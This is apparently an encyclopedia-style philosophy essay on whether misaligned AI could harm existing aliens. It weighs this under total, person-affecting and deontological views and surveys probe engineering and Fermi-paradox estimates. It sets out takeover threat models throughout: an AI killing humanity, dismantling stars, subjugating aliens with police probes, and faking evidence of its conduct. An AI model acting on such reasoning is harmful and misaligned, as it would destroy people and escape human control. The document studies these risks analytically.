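# Harming existing aliens and losing potential value: person-affecting and deontological reasons to prevent misaligned AI

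## What is the difference between losing potential value and harming beings who exist?

A misaligned AI is one whose aims conflict with the interests of humans and other sentient beings. If it were powerful enough to act despite human opposition, it could kill everyone on Earth. It could also spread beyond Earth and use the matter and energy of other stars for its own ends, so the good lives those stars might have supported would never begin. Killing everyone on Earth would harm beings who exist, while preventing those future lives would be a loss of potential value, which is an unusual kind of loss because nobody suffers it.

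Much of the moral case for preventing misalignment rests on potential value, and many of the people who make this case are longtermists. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermism as, roughly, the view that making the long-term future go better is among the key moral priorities of our time. Longtermists pay special attention to existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk this century. The simplest moral theory behind this concern is the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, no matter who has it.

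On many rival theories, we have little or no reason to act for the sake of lives that would never begin. People who hold those theories can still fear misaligned AI for the sake of everyone now alive, but they wouldn't count the disaster as cosmic in scale. It might still be cosmic in scale if the AI reached inhabited worlds, because the aliens already living there would be victims in the ordinary sense. Philosophers have published little on that possibility.

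### Bostrom's estimate of astronomical waste

The best-known argument from potential value is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and an advanced civilisation could use that energy to create sentient beings with worthwhile lives. Every year of delay in settling the reachable universe therefore loses some of this potential value.

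To estimate the loss, he assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own, holds about 10¹³ stars. One estimate available at the time was that advanced nanotechnology could extract 10⁴² operations per second of computing power from a single star, which gives 10⁵⁵ for the whole supercluster. The human brain was typically estimated to need 10¹⁷ operations per second or less, so the supercluster could run 10³⁸ simulated human minds at any moment. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

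Bostrom also offered a lower figure, which counts only biological humans, for readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person. With 10¹⁰ people living around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ biological humans, and a single second of delay would still mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. He mentioned a much higher estimate too, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but disliked its premise that a civilisation could put all the lost energy to productive use. All these inputs are uncertain (the figure for computing power per star comes from an unpublished manuscript), but Bostrom's conclusion requires only that the true number be enormous.

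Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed, even though by his calculation settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity. Our actions are unlikely to delay settlement by more than years or decades, a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose us nearly all of that future. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The figure can be reconstructed by assuming that the usable future lasts at least a billion years, one per cent of which is at least 10 million.

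Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost by delaying expansion, but a reference entry entitled *astronomical waste* notes that later authors usually mean the value lost when expansion fails or is flawed. The later usage fits misaligned AI better, because an AI that seized the stars for its own purposes would replace a good future rather than delay it.

Bostrom's argument assumes that the future lives would be worth living, which he considered a weak assumption about any civilisation able to settle a supercluster. It also assumes that value adds up across lives, so that one person's welfare does not count for less because many others are also happy, and that welfare does not lose value merely by coming later. He did not think that the reader had to be a utilitarian. Someone who finds value in noble character, meaningful relationships or aesthetic appreciation can reach the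 same conclusion, provided that these goods also add up. The assumptions about adding value across lives and over time can be relaxed somewhat. If variety matters, so that the billionth similar life adds less than the first, the conclusion still holds as long as some significant part of the good keeps accumulating. Bostrom also allowed some discounting of the future.

The argument does not depend on space travel either. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley 2021) assumes that humanity has only a 0.1% chance of surviving the billion years until Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century. The expected number of future people is then 10¹⁴, more than 10,000 times the present population. This is far smaller than Bostrom's figure but still large enough to dominate any sum that includes it.

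Bostrom's figures all count human lives. He mentions aliens once, as possible rivals for resources, in a footnote where he notes that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that nobody else will have settled it before us. He does not ask what would happen to aliens if human settlers or their machines arrived first.

### What extinction costs people now alive

In the last part of the paper, Bostrom considers utilitarians who do not accept the total view. A "person-affecting" utilitarian believes our obligations are mainly to people who exist now and those who will come to exist. On this view, human extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse, not because later generations would never exist.

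For a person-affecting utilitarian, the stakes are then much smaller. Sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003, or about 240 billion years of life in total. Bostrom placed a disaster of that size in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would be a "very important but not completely dominating concern" for this utilitarian, and where she should direct her efforts would depend on where she could do the most good.

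Bostrom then suggested that the stakes could be astronomical after all, because some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the settled universe if medicine learned to halt and reverse ageing. He argued that technological forecasts have such a poor record that nobody should put the chance of this below about 1%. If extra resources could keep improving a life, by expanding the mind and prolonging experience for perhaps billions of subjective years, then even a small chance of that life would have immense expected value. He admitted that extra resources might not do this. Money buys rapidly less well-being once basic needs are met, and it is not obvious that cosmic resources would do better.

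A 2019 blog post, *person affecting views may be dominated*, points out that faster computation could pack more subjective years into each calendar year. Gustafsson and Kosonen's *Prudential Longtermism* accepts that the straightforward argument from enormous future populations fails on person-affecting views, but argues that a small chance of anti-ageing treatment or mind uploading could still make the far future the main thing at stake for a living person. These arguments let a small probability of a vast benefit govern the decision. A reader who distrusts such reasoning would count a loss of only roughly 40 years of life per person.

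The prospect of very long lives also changes the practical advice. The total utilitarian should always prefer safety to speed. Bostrom's person-affecting utilitarian needs the people alive today to survive until the benefits arrive, so she must weigh their risk of dying in a catastrophe against their risk of dying of old age before then. That pushes her towards faster development. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) returns to this trade-off for existing people and lists aliens among the "arcane" matters it leaves for another occasion.

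The 2003 definition does not exclude aliens. An alien alive today is a "currently existing person" in every sense that could matter to a utilitarian, as long as its life can go well or badly for it. Yet the tally in that part of the paper includes only six billion humans.

### Moral views that set possible lives aside

Philosophers now use "person-affecting" for a family of theories. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, defines them as theories that let the moral weight of someone's welfare depend on when that person exists, or on whether they would exist in any case. Three of the views he distinguishes matter most here. Presentism gives full weight to people alive at the time of the choice and treats future people as extra. Necessitarianism gives full weight to necessary beings, who will exist whichever option we choose, and treats as extra the contingent beings whose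 existence depends on our choice. Actualism gives full weight to everyone who ever exists, given the choice we actually make. Although these definitions refer to persons, they depend on when and whether someone exists rather than on species, so they extend easily to any being with welfare.

Thornley illustrates the disagreement with a choice between two donations. For $4,500, a donor can save a child from malaria and give that child about 70 more years of good life. Giving the same money to an organisation that works against nuclear war might raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). If survival would lead to 10¹⁷ good lives of 70 years each, the second donation yields an expected 700 years of good life, which makes it ten times better on the total view. A natural objection, which person-affecting theories turn into a principle, is that the child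 exists whatever the donor does, while most of the 700 years would go to people who need never exist.

The principle is attractive because of two ideas. The first is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. Together, these ideas lead to something close to the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy ..."

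If the welfare of extra people never matters, as this neutrality implies, then it would be wrong to impose even a small burden on existing people to prevent the creation of a huge number of awful lives. Many find that incredible and adopt an asymmetric version, on which extra lives count only if they are miserable. A separate difficulty, the non-identity problem, arises when a choice determines who will exist. Suppose that we can create one person with a wonderful life or a different person whose life is barely worth living. Neither would have existed under the other choice, so creating the worse-off person seems to wrong nobody. "Narrow" person-affecting theories accept that either choice is permissible, while "wide" theories treat the two possible people as counterparts and require us to create the happier one. Thornley thinks that we should reject all person-affecting views. He argues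 from imaginary cases of fission, in which one person divides into two, that these views either face problems much like those they were meant to avoid or give up their founding idea.

The non-identity problem explains why Bostrom's person-affecting utilitarian has so little reason to act for the sake of future generations. Almost any action with a significant effect on the future changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg, and so changes which people will exist. As Bostrom noted, there will then typically be no future person whom the action makes better or worse off. An alien already alive on a distant planet exists whatever we choose, so the non-identity problem doesn't weaken its claim on us.

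Greaves and colleagues concede that on a person-affecting approach extinction "would not be so bad". They argue that people drawn to such views should still be longtermists, because advanced AI systems could greatly influence human affairs for a very long time, and we can affect whether those systems have good values. This argument works best for wide person-affecting theories. A badly governed future would mostly contain people who would not have existed in a better-governed one, so on a narrow theory it is hard to say whom the bad government wrongs. And if the AI kills everybody, there are no later generations for it to govern, so the person-affecting concern is again the harm to people already alive.

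Deontological theories reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. A deontological constraint is a moral bar on certain acts, such as killing the innocent, that holds even when the act would have the better result. The standard example, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five. If only results mattered, and there were no other consequences, the surgeon should do it. Most deontologists say the surgeon may not, and on the most familiar accounts a person may not break a constraint even to stop others from breaking it more often. Deontologists disagree about whether constraints are absolute. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast the traditional Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person with the view that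 a constraint may sometimes be broken, especially when nothing else could avert catastrophe.

Constraints of this kind usually go together with the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Someone who holds a baby's head under water does harm, while someone who walks past a baby lying face down in a puddle allows it. Many philosophers hold that, other things being equal, doing harm requires much stronger justification than allowing it. Still, allowing a death without justification can be as bad as killing, as the philosopher Warren Quinn argued in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, deny that the distinction matters in itself.

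A deontologist of this sort will find it difficult to identify a right that astronomical waste violates, because someone who never comes into existence has not been killed, robbed or enslaved. Killing an alien who exists, however, looks like the clearest kind of constraint violation.

### The same disaster with and without aliens

An invented example shows how far apart these views can lie. Its arithmetic appears in none of the works above.

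Suppose that a misaligned AI kills all 8 billion humans and then uses the surrounding stars for purposes that involve no worthwhile lives. In a second case, it also kills 10 billion aliens on a planet it reaches. The aliens were alive when humans built the AI, and their existence did not depend on anything humans did. Assume that every death counts the same, whether human or alien, and that each potential life that never begins counts as one life lost on the total view.

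| Whose lives count | Losses without the aliens | What the 10 billion aliens add |
|---|---|---|
| Only beings who exist when humans build the AI | 8 billion | 125% |
| Everyone, with the 10¹⁴ expected future people of Greaves and colleagues | about 10¹⁴ | about 0.01% |
| Everyone, with Bostrom's 10²³ biological humans | about 10²³ | 1 part in 10¹³ |
| Everyone, with Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated lives per century | about 10³⁸ | 1 part in 10²⁸ |

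If only existing victims count, including the aliens raises the toll from 8 billion to 18 billion. On the total view, the aliens add very little to the loss, even with the most cautious estimate of the future. The two figures from Bostrom's paper cover at most about a century of settlement, so over billions of years the aliens' share of the loss would be much smaller still.

On the total view, ten billion alien deaths are exactly as bad as ten billion human deaths that destroy the same amount of welfare. But the alien deaths make no practical difference, because a total utilitarian who accepts anything like Bostrom's figures already has an overwhelming reason to prevent the disaster. Aliens might matter more to her as possible settlers than as victims. If they would have filled the nearby stars with good lives of their own, human extinction by itself would waste less of the universe than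 those figures suggest, and an AI that destroyed both species would waste more than one that destroyed only humans.

Presentists, necessitarians and actualists would all count the 10 billion aliens, because in the example the aliens are alive at the time of the choice and their existence doesn't depend on it. They would all leave out the 10³⁸ potential lives. The actualist's reason, which is slightly odd, is that those people never become actual if the AI kills everyone. If the aliens were instead born a million years after the AI leaves Earth, the three theories may give different answers.

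The doubling also depends on counting deaths rather than years of life lost. If each living human has a 1% chance of a billion subjective years, each loses an expected 10 million years, and 10 billion aliens with 40 years left apiece add only about five parts in a million to the total loss. The aliens' deaths would again matter about as much as the humans' if the aliens could also have lived that long, and it would be arbitrary to assume without a reason that only one species has that prospect.

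Deontologists will be wary of the whole table, because constraints are not quantities to add up. Killing 8 billion people already violates the constraint against killing as fully as possible. Still, each of the 10 billion aliens has its own claim against being killed, separate from the claims of the humans. It is less clear whether the people who build the AI would violate that claim, since the AI does the killing, long after they are dead, on a planet they may never have known was inhabited.

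The example assumes all the facts that are hardest to establish, including that the aliens exist. Given that those facts are in doubt, do person-affecting and deontological views give us a strong reason to prevent misaligned AI on the grounds that an AI built on Earth might kill or subjugate existing aliens?

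## Could an AI from Earth reach and harm aliens?

An AI built on Earth could harm aliens only if it had a use for other star systems, could reach them, and found aliens there who couldn't stop it. The best-known engineering study suggests that it could reach other star systems. Whether aliens live there is much less certain. Serious estimates range from us being alone in the observable universe to other civilisations having already filled most of it.

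### Why an AI might take other stars

A misaligned AI could be dangerous without hating anyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares considers an AI that is indifferent to sentient life and can pursue its goals better with more resources. It would collect energy from any source that provides more than the collection uses. The biosphere contains some energy, and the Sun contains vastly more. If the AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, Earth would freeze over even if the AI didn't attack living things directly.

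Other stars would be useful for the same reason. An AI whose goal was to make titanium cubes could make more of them with more matter. One whose goal was to calculate the digits of pi could get further with more energy, and one whose only goal was to keep a machine running forever could build spares around distant stars. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to acquire the same means. This applies less to modest goals. An AI built to run one factory for ten years would have little use for another galaxy, and nobody knows how likely a misaligned AI is to have more demanding goals.

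An AI with demanding aims would also have reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach. Soares suggests that burning the biosphere for fuel could be worthwhile for such an AI, since any gain in speed would let its probes reach more galaxies.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) lists further motives that alien civilisations might have for spreading through space. Spreading out protects against local disasters such as a nearby supernova. A civilisation might also seize the universe just to keep rivals from using it, since it can foresee that they will reason the same way. It might even send "police probes" everywhere to stop its own dissidents from escaping. An AI could have any of these motives, so even one with no use for distant stars might want machines there.

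### How far and how fast probes could spread

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out what expansion through space would require, using only known physics. They assumed that people will eventually be able to control any process that happens in nature, and that machines can do any task a person can do.

The project would start with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines there would mine the planet, turn its material into solar collectors and launch them into orbit around the Sun. The collectors would beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining. With this added power, the machines would finish dismantling the planet in about 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

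The collectors would then power the launch of probes towards other galaxies. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that can copy itself from whatever material it finds. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed a 30-gram replicator, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak tree. Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, would accelerate the probes, so the probes would need rockets only to slow down on arrival. Faster probes can reach more galaxies before cosmic expansion makes the galaxies too distant, but they need better rockets to slow down.

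| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Rocket for slowing down | Galaxies within reach | Sunlight needed for all launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These figures allow for two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, where a collision with a speck of dust could destroy a probe. If each replicator weighed 500 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as a reasonable upper limit, the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still very little time on a cosmic scale.

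After arriving in a galaxy, a replicator would build its own collectors and send probes to the galaxy's other stars. The probes could reach nearly every star within two or three generations of copying. Armstrong and Sandberg remark that if someone sent out probes to wipe out young civilisations, the probes would miss very few.

The designers consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. If large dust particles were ten times as common, probes would struggle to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. But slower probes could still reach the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars. Nobody has yet built a self-replicating probe, but *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) also concludes that such machines could quickly fill the whole Galaxy.

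A probe travelling between galaxies at half the speed of light would need about 200 million years to cover 100 million light years, so any aliens it found might not have existed when it left.

### Ways to harm aliens

Soares described the most direct kind of harm in a 2023 parable. It appears in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the parable, an AI becomes superintelligent while its engineers are reassuring one another that it won't be obsessed with a single simple goal. It burns every human and the whole biosphere for fuel, pulls the hydrogen out of the Sun, and spreads at close to the speed of light to rip apart other stars, "including the stars that fledgling alien civilizations orbit". The aliens and their children burn to death. The AI,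 which has no feelings, then fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that nobody is left to watch. In these shows, vaguely human figures perform dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training.

Soares and Yudkowsky are answering people who think it might be no great loss if a cleverer successor replaced humanity. They call their own values cosmopolitan, meaning that they care about minds of every kind. They argue that most possible minds would not share this attitude, so a superintelligence built in haste would probably shut every other civilisation out of its region of the universe. They say that we should not let such a mind kill its neighbours "or prevent any neighbors from ever coming into existence". The difference between killing existing aliens and preventing future ones matters greatly on person-affecting and deontological views, but Soares and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't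 depend on it. They also don't estimate how likely it is that any aliens live in the AI's path, so their parable illustrates a possible harm but doesn't show that it is probable.

Taking stars apart is also one of the more speculative technologies, according to *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page of the book's online material, which points out that the hydrogen in stars could supply energy through fusion. But an AI could kill the inhabitants of a star system with much simpler methods. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that half of Mercury's mass would be enough to surround the Sun completely at Mercury's distance. A similar swarm around an alien star would block its light from any planet further out. The AI would be taking a resource the aliens depend on, and might never need to land on their planet.

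An AI could also harm aliens by conquering them and leaving them alive. One of Soares's reasons for expecting an AI to kill humans is that a species that has built one superintelligence could build another. A young alien civilisation might pose the same threat. An AI could respond by exterminating it, or by stationing something like Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes in its system to destroy any advanced computer or spacecraft it built. In the second case, the aliens would live under the permanent rule of an AI that they could neither fight nor persuade.

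A hostile radio signal would arrive sooner than any probe. Over 100 million light years, it would arrive 100 million years before a probe travelling at half the speed of light. It might carry a computer program, or plans for a machine that looks useful but would harm its builders. This route is much more speculative than the others, because the aliens would have to receive the message, understand it and choose to act on it. It could only harm a civilisation with radio telescopes, which could protect itself by refusing to run or build anything it didn't understand.

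The most extreme possibility is that an expanding civilisation triggers "false vacuum decay", a change in the state of space itself that would spread at the speed of light and in effect destroy the universe. No civilisation in its path could defend itself. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) mention this only in passing, in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, and credit the suggestion to Adam Brown.

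### Which aliens could defend themselves?

Except for vacuum decay, these dangers threaten some aliens far more than others. Vulnerable aliens include animal-like creatures, societies without advanced technology, and young civilisations like ours that live around a single star. None of these could resist an AI that had already taken over a planet.

Defended aliens have spread across many stars and have machines as capable as the AI's own. A tiny replicator that lands in an empty system can take years to build up its industry. In a system that defended aliens already control, it would have to do this within their reach. Armstrong and Sandberg think that older civilisations have a significant first-mover advantage, and they consider the possibility that probes already in place could stop newcomers from building their own. A war with an AI could still kill many defended aliens, but it might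 never start. Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about whether expanding civilisations would fight when they met or settle on peaceful borders.

Some vulnerable aliens may live in territory that a stronger civilisation controls. An AI from Earth would have to get past that civilisation to harm them, and the civilisation may already have power over them.

### How many aliens would an AI find?

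The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the vast number of places where intelligent life could arise and the absence of any sign of it. Researchers often use the Drake equation to estimate how many civilisations there should be. It multiplies factors such as the number of suitable planets, the chance that life begins on one, and the chance that intelligence follows.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from treating these factors as if we knew them. When they replaced the single numbers with ranges that reflect scientists' uncertainty, they found a substantial probability that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, even before accounting for the fact that we haven't seen any.

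Suppose, as an invented example, that it is equally likely that one star in 10¹⁰ or one in 10³⁰ produces a civilisation. The observable universe has about 5 × 10²² stars, so the first rate would give about five trillion civilisations and the second would almost certainly give none. The average is about 2.5 trillion, even though there is a 50% chance that there are none.

The reason intelligence might be so rare also matters. If life itself hardly ever begins, an AI would find nothing to harm. If life is common but rarely becomes intelligent, an AI could find a great many animals, none of them able to object.

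Hanson and colleagues instead try to infer the number of civilisations from how early humans appeared. They assume that evolution must pass through several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet's lifetime. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *T* is then proportional to *Tⁿ*. With six steps, their middle estimate, doubling the available time makes success 64 times as likely. Most advanced life should therefore appear in the far future, around small stars that can burn for trillions of years, which makes humans look strangely early.

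Hanson and colleagues propose a deadline as the explanation. "Loud" civilisations, which expand quickly and visibly change the space they control, will soon fill the universe, and no independent civilisation can arise in a region they already hold. The model is fitted to three pieces of evidence. Earth's history suggests the number of hard steps. If humans could become a loud civilisation, our own date is a sample of when such civilisations arise. We also don't see huge alien territories in the sky, which suggests that loud civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light. At such speeds they arrive soon after their light does, so they already control most of the places from which they could have been seen coming.

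On these assumptions, loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, with roughly one for every million galaxies. If our descendants or our machines expand too, they should meet another loud civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years. An AI from Earth would then meet defended aliens. Until then, it could meet only "quiet" ones, who don't expand or don't last.

Quiet civilisations are also rare in this model, unless very few of them ever become loud. If only one in *R* does, Hanson and colleagues calculate that *R* would have to exceed 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy. It would have to exceed ten million for us to expect one there now, assuming each lasts a million years.

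However, an AI would spread through far more than one galaxy. The following rough calculation is not in the paper. If *R* is 1,000, about 1,000 quiet civilisations should arise for each loud one, so perhaps 1,000 arise within the AI's eventual territory over two billion years. If each lasts a million years, an average of 0.5 would be alive when the AI arrived. If each lasts 100 million years, the average would be about 50. The number of potential victims therefore depends as much on how long quiet civilisations last as on how many arise.

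Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, avoids the hard-steps assumption, which he notes that critics have forcefully challenged. He models artificial "infections", by which he means anything that spreads by itself from galaxy to galaxy and leaves each one unable to produce observers like us. An expanding AI would fit this description. In the simplified case of a universe that does not expand, the infected fraction *f* after time *T* is

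*f* = 1 − exp(−*λT* − (π/3)*nλu*³*T*⁴)

where *λ* is the rate at which each galaxy produces infections, *n* is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, and *u* is the speed at which infections spread. The term *λT* covers infections that begin in the galaxy itself, and the longer term covers those that arrive from elsewhere. The longer term grows with the fourth power of time because each infection fills a volume that grows as the cube of time, while new ones keep starting at a constant rate.

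Kipping's full calculation includes the expansion of the universe. If infections could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full today if one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. With a later starting date of 7.3 billion years, the threshold rises to one galaxy in 240,000. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Since no infection has reached us, either infections are extremely rare or we live in one of the remaining gaps. These thresholds apply only to civilisations that start an infection, so they don't limit how common aliens who never leave home could be.

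### Estimates that depend on our own existence

Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying Anthropic Effects on the Fermi Paradox* (2019) gives the highest estimate of how crowded space will be. He concluded that, in expectation, other civilisations will have colonised 95% of the reachable universe by the time intelligence from Earth arrives, and will eventually reach about 70% of the rest.

The 95% figure depends on the self-indication assumption, which says we should treat our own existence as evidence for theories on which there are more observers like us. If two theories are otherwise equally likely, but one predicts a thousand times as many civilisations at our stage, we should consider that one a thousand times as probable. We see no sign of aliens, which limits how common civilisations can be, but the assumption still favours theories with as many of them as our observations allow.

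Kipping shows that if civilisations and infections become more common together, a higher rate *λ* produces more observers but also leaves less room for them. The number of observers is proportional to *λe*^(−*kλ*), where *k* is a constant that depends on the speed and starting date. This number is greatest when about 63% of the universe is infected. Applying the same rule to the model of Hanson and colleagues favours larger values of *R*, and therefore more quiet civilisations.

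The main rival to the self-indication assumption is the self-sampling assumption, under which we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Kipping points out that, on this rule, our existence alone is very weak evidence about how full the universe is, because every observer would live in a gap even if infections had filled almost all of it. He adds that there is no definitive theory of how to draw conclusions from our own existence, which philosophers call anthropic reasoning. Someone who rejects the self-indication assumption should therefore set the 95% figure aside.

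None of these authors asked what a hostile AI would find, so the last column of this table is an inference from their models.

| Estimate | Other civilisations | Whom an AI from Earth would meet |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues | A substantial chance that there are none in the observable universe | Possibly nobody, or only simpler life |
| Hanson and colleagues | About one loud civilisation per million galaxies | Few living quiet civilisations, then defended aliens at the border |
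| Finnveden | 95% of reachable space already colonised | Mostly defended aliens |
| Kipping | Expanders very rare, unless we live in a gap | Any number of vulnerable aliens who never expand |

All four estimates concern intelligent life or civilisations, so they leave out alien animals, which are the aliens most likely to be defenceless against an AI. On Earth, animals lived for more than half a billion years before humans built a radio. If other planets have similar histories and a typical civilisation lasts for a million years, a probe that arrived at a random time would be about 500 times as likely to find animals without a civilisation as to find a civilisation. This ratio assumes that every planet with animals eventually produces a civilisation, and it would be higher if most never do.

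### Reasons to expect no harm

An AI might destroy humanity and never leave the solar system. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) argues that a civilisation able to settle the Galaxy would still need a motive strong enough to outweigh the costs and risks, and that one whose star was dying might move elsewhere without spreading any further. The moral question here concerns a single AI from a single planet, and that AI could easily stay where it is. So it doesn't help much to give the usual reply, that a few civilisations would spread even if most stayed at home, and that a few would be enough to fill the Galaxy.

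A better reply is that, on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a few hours of sunlight are enough to launch the probes, so even a weak motive could be sufficient. An AI might still hesitate to release machines that copy themselves. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) cites a warning by the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman that uncontrolled replicating probes could become a dangerous infection of the Galaxy, and that advanced civilisations may avoid them for this reason. But an AI could reduce this danger by sending its probes directly to distant targets. This would require only two or three generations of copying, which leaves little opportunity for the probes to drift from their original purpose.

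The AI might also expand and find no one. If expansion is as easy as Armstrong and Sandberg claim, civilisations that could expand must be rare in our part of the universe, or their machines would probably be here already. They calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies. If expansion is very hard, there may be plenty of civilisations, but an AI from Earth would struggle to reach them too. Evidence that an AI could reach aliens is therefore also evidence that there are fewer advanced aliens for it to reach. This doesn't apply to alien animals or to societies without space travel, because we wouldn't expect to see them however many there were.

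Even if the AI found aliens, it might spare them because that would take so few of its resources. In a reply to Soares's essay, a commenter named Paul guessed that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humanity, so even a tiny preference for keeping humans alive could be enough for it to spare them. He pointed out that people would happily spend more than a trillionth of their resources on many things, including helping aliens. By the same reasoning, an AI that left one inhabited system alone would give up about four trillionths of the Milky Way's stars.

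In some ways, aliens would be safer than humans on Paul's account. He thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mainly because a weak AI might kill to win power, or because rival AIs might grab resources in a war. An AI that had already spread across galaxies would be too strong to need to kill for power, although rival AIs might still race each other for alien stars. Soares is less hopeful, because he thinks giving an AI even a little concern for us is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also warns that an AI that cared slightly about something like humans might replace them with an improved imitation, and an AI that cared slightly about aliens might do the same to them.

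Fear of stronger powers could also restrain an AI. Another commenter on Soares's essay mentions uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond as a reason to let humans live. An AI that expects to meet older civilisations can't be sure what they will tolerate, and it can't undo an extinction. Keeping weaker species alive, including its makers, could show that it was safe to deal with and avoid provoking a civilisation that wanted to protect them. However, an AI that considered only the effects of its own actions would hold back only if it expected somebody to find out how it had treated them. It might fake the evidence, or guess that its powerful neighbours cared as little about primitive life as it did.

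An AI is also most likely to show this kind of restraint where it would protect the fewest aliens. In a universe as crowded as the one Finnveden describes, an AI would have good reason to fear its neighbours, but they would already control most of the places where it could find defenceless aliens. If nobody else had expanded, the AI might find many vulnerable worlds and have no neighbours to fear.

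## Which distant aliens count as existing people?

An alien victim could count as existing because it is alive today, because it will live whatever we choose, or only because it is alive when the AI arrives. The difference matters little for people on Earth, because an AI could kill us within our lifetimes, but it matters a great deal for aliens, because an AI might take thousands or millions of years to reach them.

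Suppose that aliens live on a planet 1,000 light years away and that we must decide today whether to build an AI. If we build it, it will launch a probe in 20 years at 99% of the speed of light. The probe will arrive about 1,030 years from now and kill everyone on the planet. Light that leaves Earth today will arrive about 30 years before the probe.

| Alien | Alive today? | Will live whatever we choose? | Alive when the probe arrives? |
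|---|---|---|---|
| Born today, natural lifespan 80 years | Yes | Yes | No |
| Born today, natural lifespan 5,000 years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Born in 980 years, natural lifespan 80 years | No | Yes | Yes, aged 50 |
| Born in 1,010 years, natural lifespan 80 years | No | Perhaps not | Yes, aged 20 |

The probe kills everyone in the table except the short-lived alien born today. Of these victims, presentism counts only the one with a lifespan of 5,000 years. Necessitarianism also counts the one born in 980 years, because nothing we do today can affect the planet before light from Earth reaches it. Actualism counts all of them if we build the AI.

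### Aliens alive today

For a presentist, an AI can only harm aliens who are alive today and will still be alive when it arrives. An AI that launches in *T* years and covers *D* light years at a fraction *b* of the speed of light arrives after *T* + *D*/*b* years. If it launches in 20 years, it can reach an alien with 80 years left only if the alien is within about 59 light years at 99% of the speed of light, or 30 light years at half the speed of light. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. An AI that needed a million years to arrive would reach almost nobody who is alive today.

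The exceptions would be aliens who live for a million years or more. No animal on Earth lives nearly that long, so these aliens would probably owe their long lives to technology. A civilisation that can prevent ageing may well have advanced machines too, which would make it harder for an AI to kill. Strict presentists can therefore expect few victims beyond the nearest stars.

Some presentists are less strict. *The Scope of Presentist Objections to Longtermism* (Terán 2025) distinguishes four versions of the view. Strong presentism gives future beings no weight. Weak presentism gives each future being less weight than a present one, but enough future beings can outweigh present ones. Lexical presentism gives any present being priority over any number of future ones. Decreasing presentism gives future beings less weight the further away they are in time.

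These versions treat distant aliens very differently. If a weak presentist gave each future alien a tenth of the weight of a living human, 80 billion aliens would matter as much as everyone on Earth. A lexical presentist would never sacrifice a living human for future aliens, but she could still count them as a further reason to prevent misaligned AI, since that protects both humans and aliens. Under decreasing presentism, an alien's weight depends on the discount rate. At 0.1% a year, an alien who will live 1,000 years from now keeps about 37% of its weight, while one who will live a million years from now keeps less than one part in 10⁴⁰⁰.

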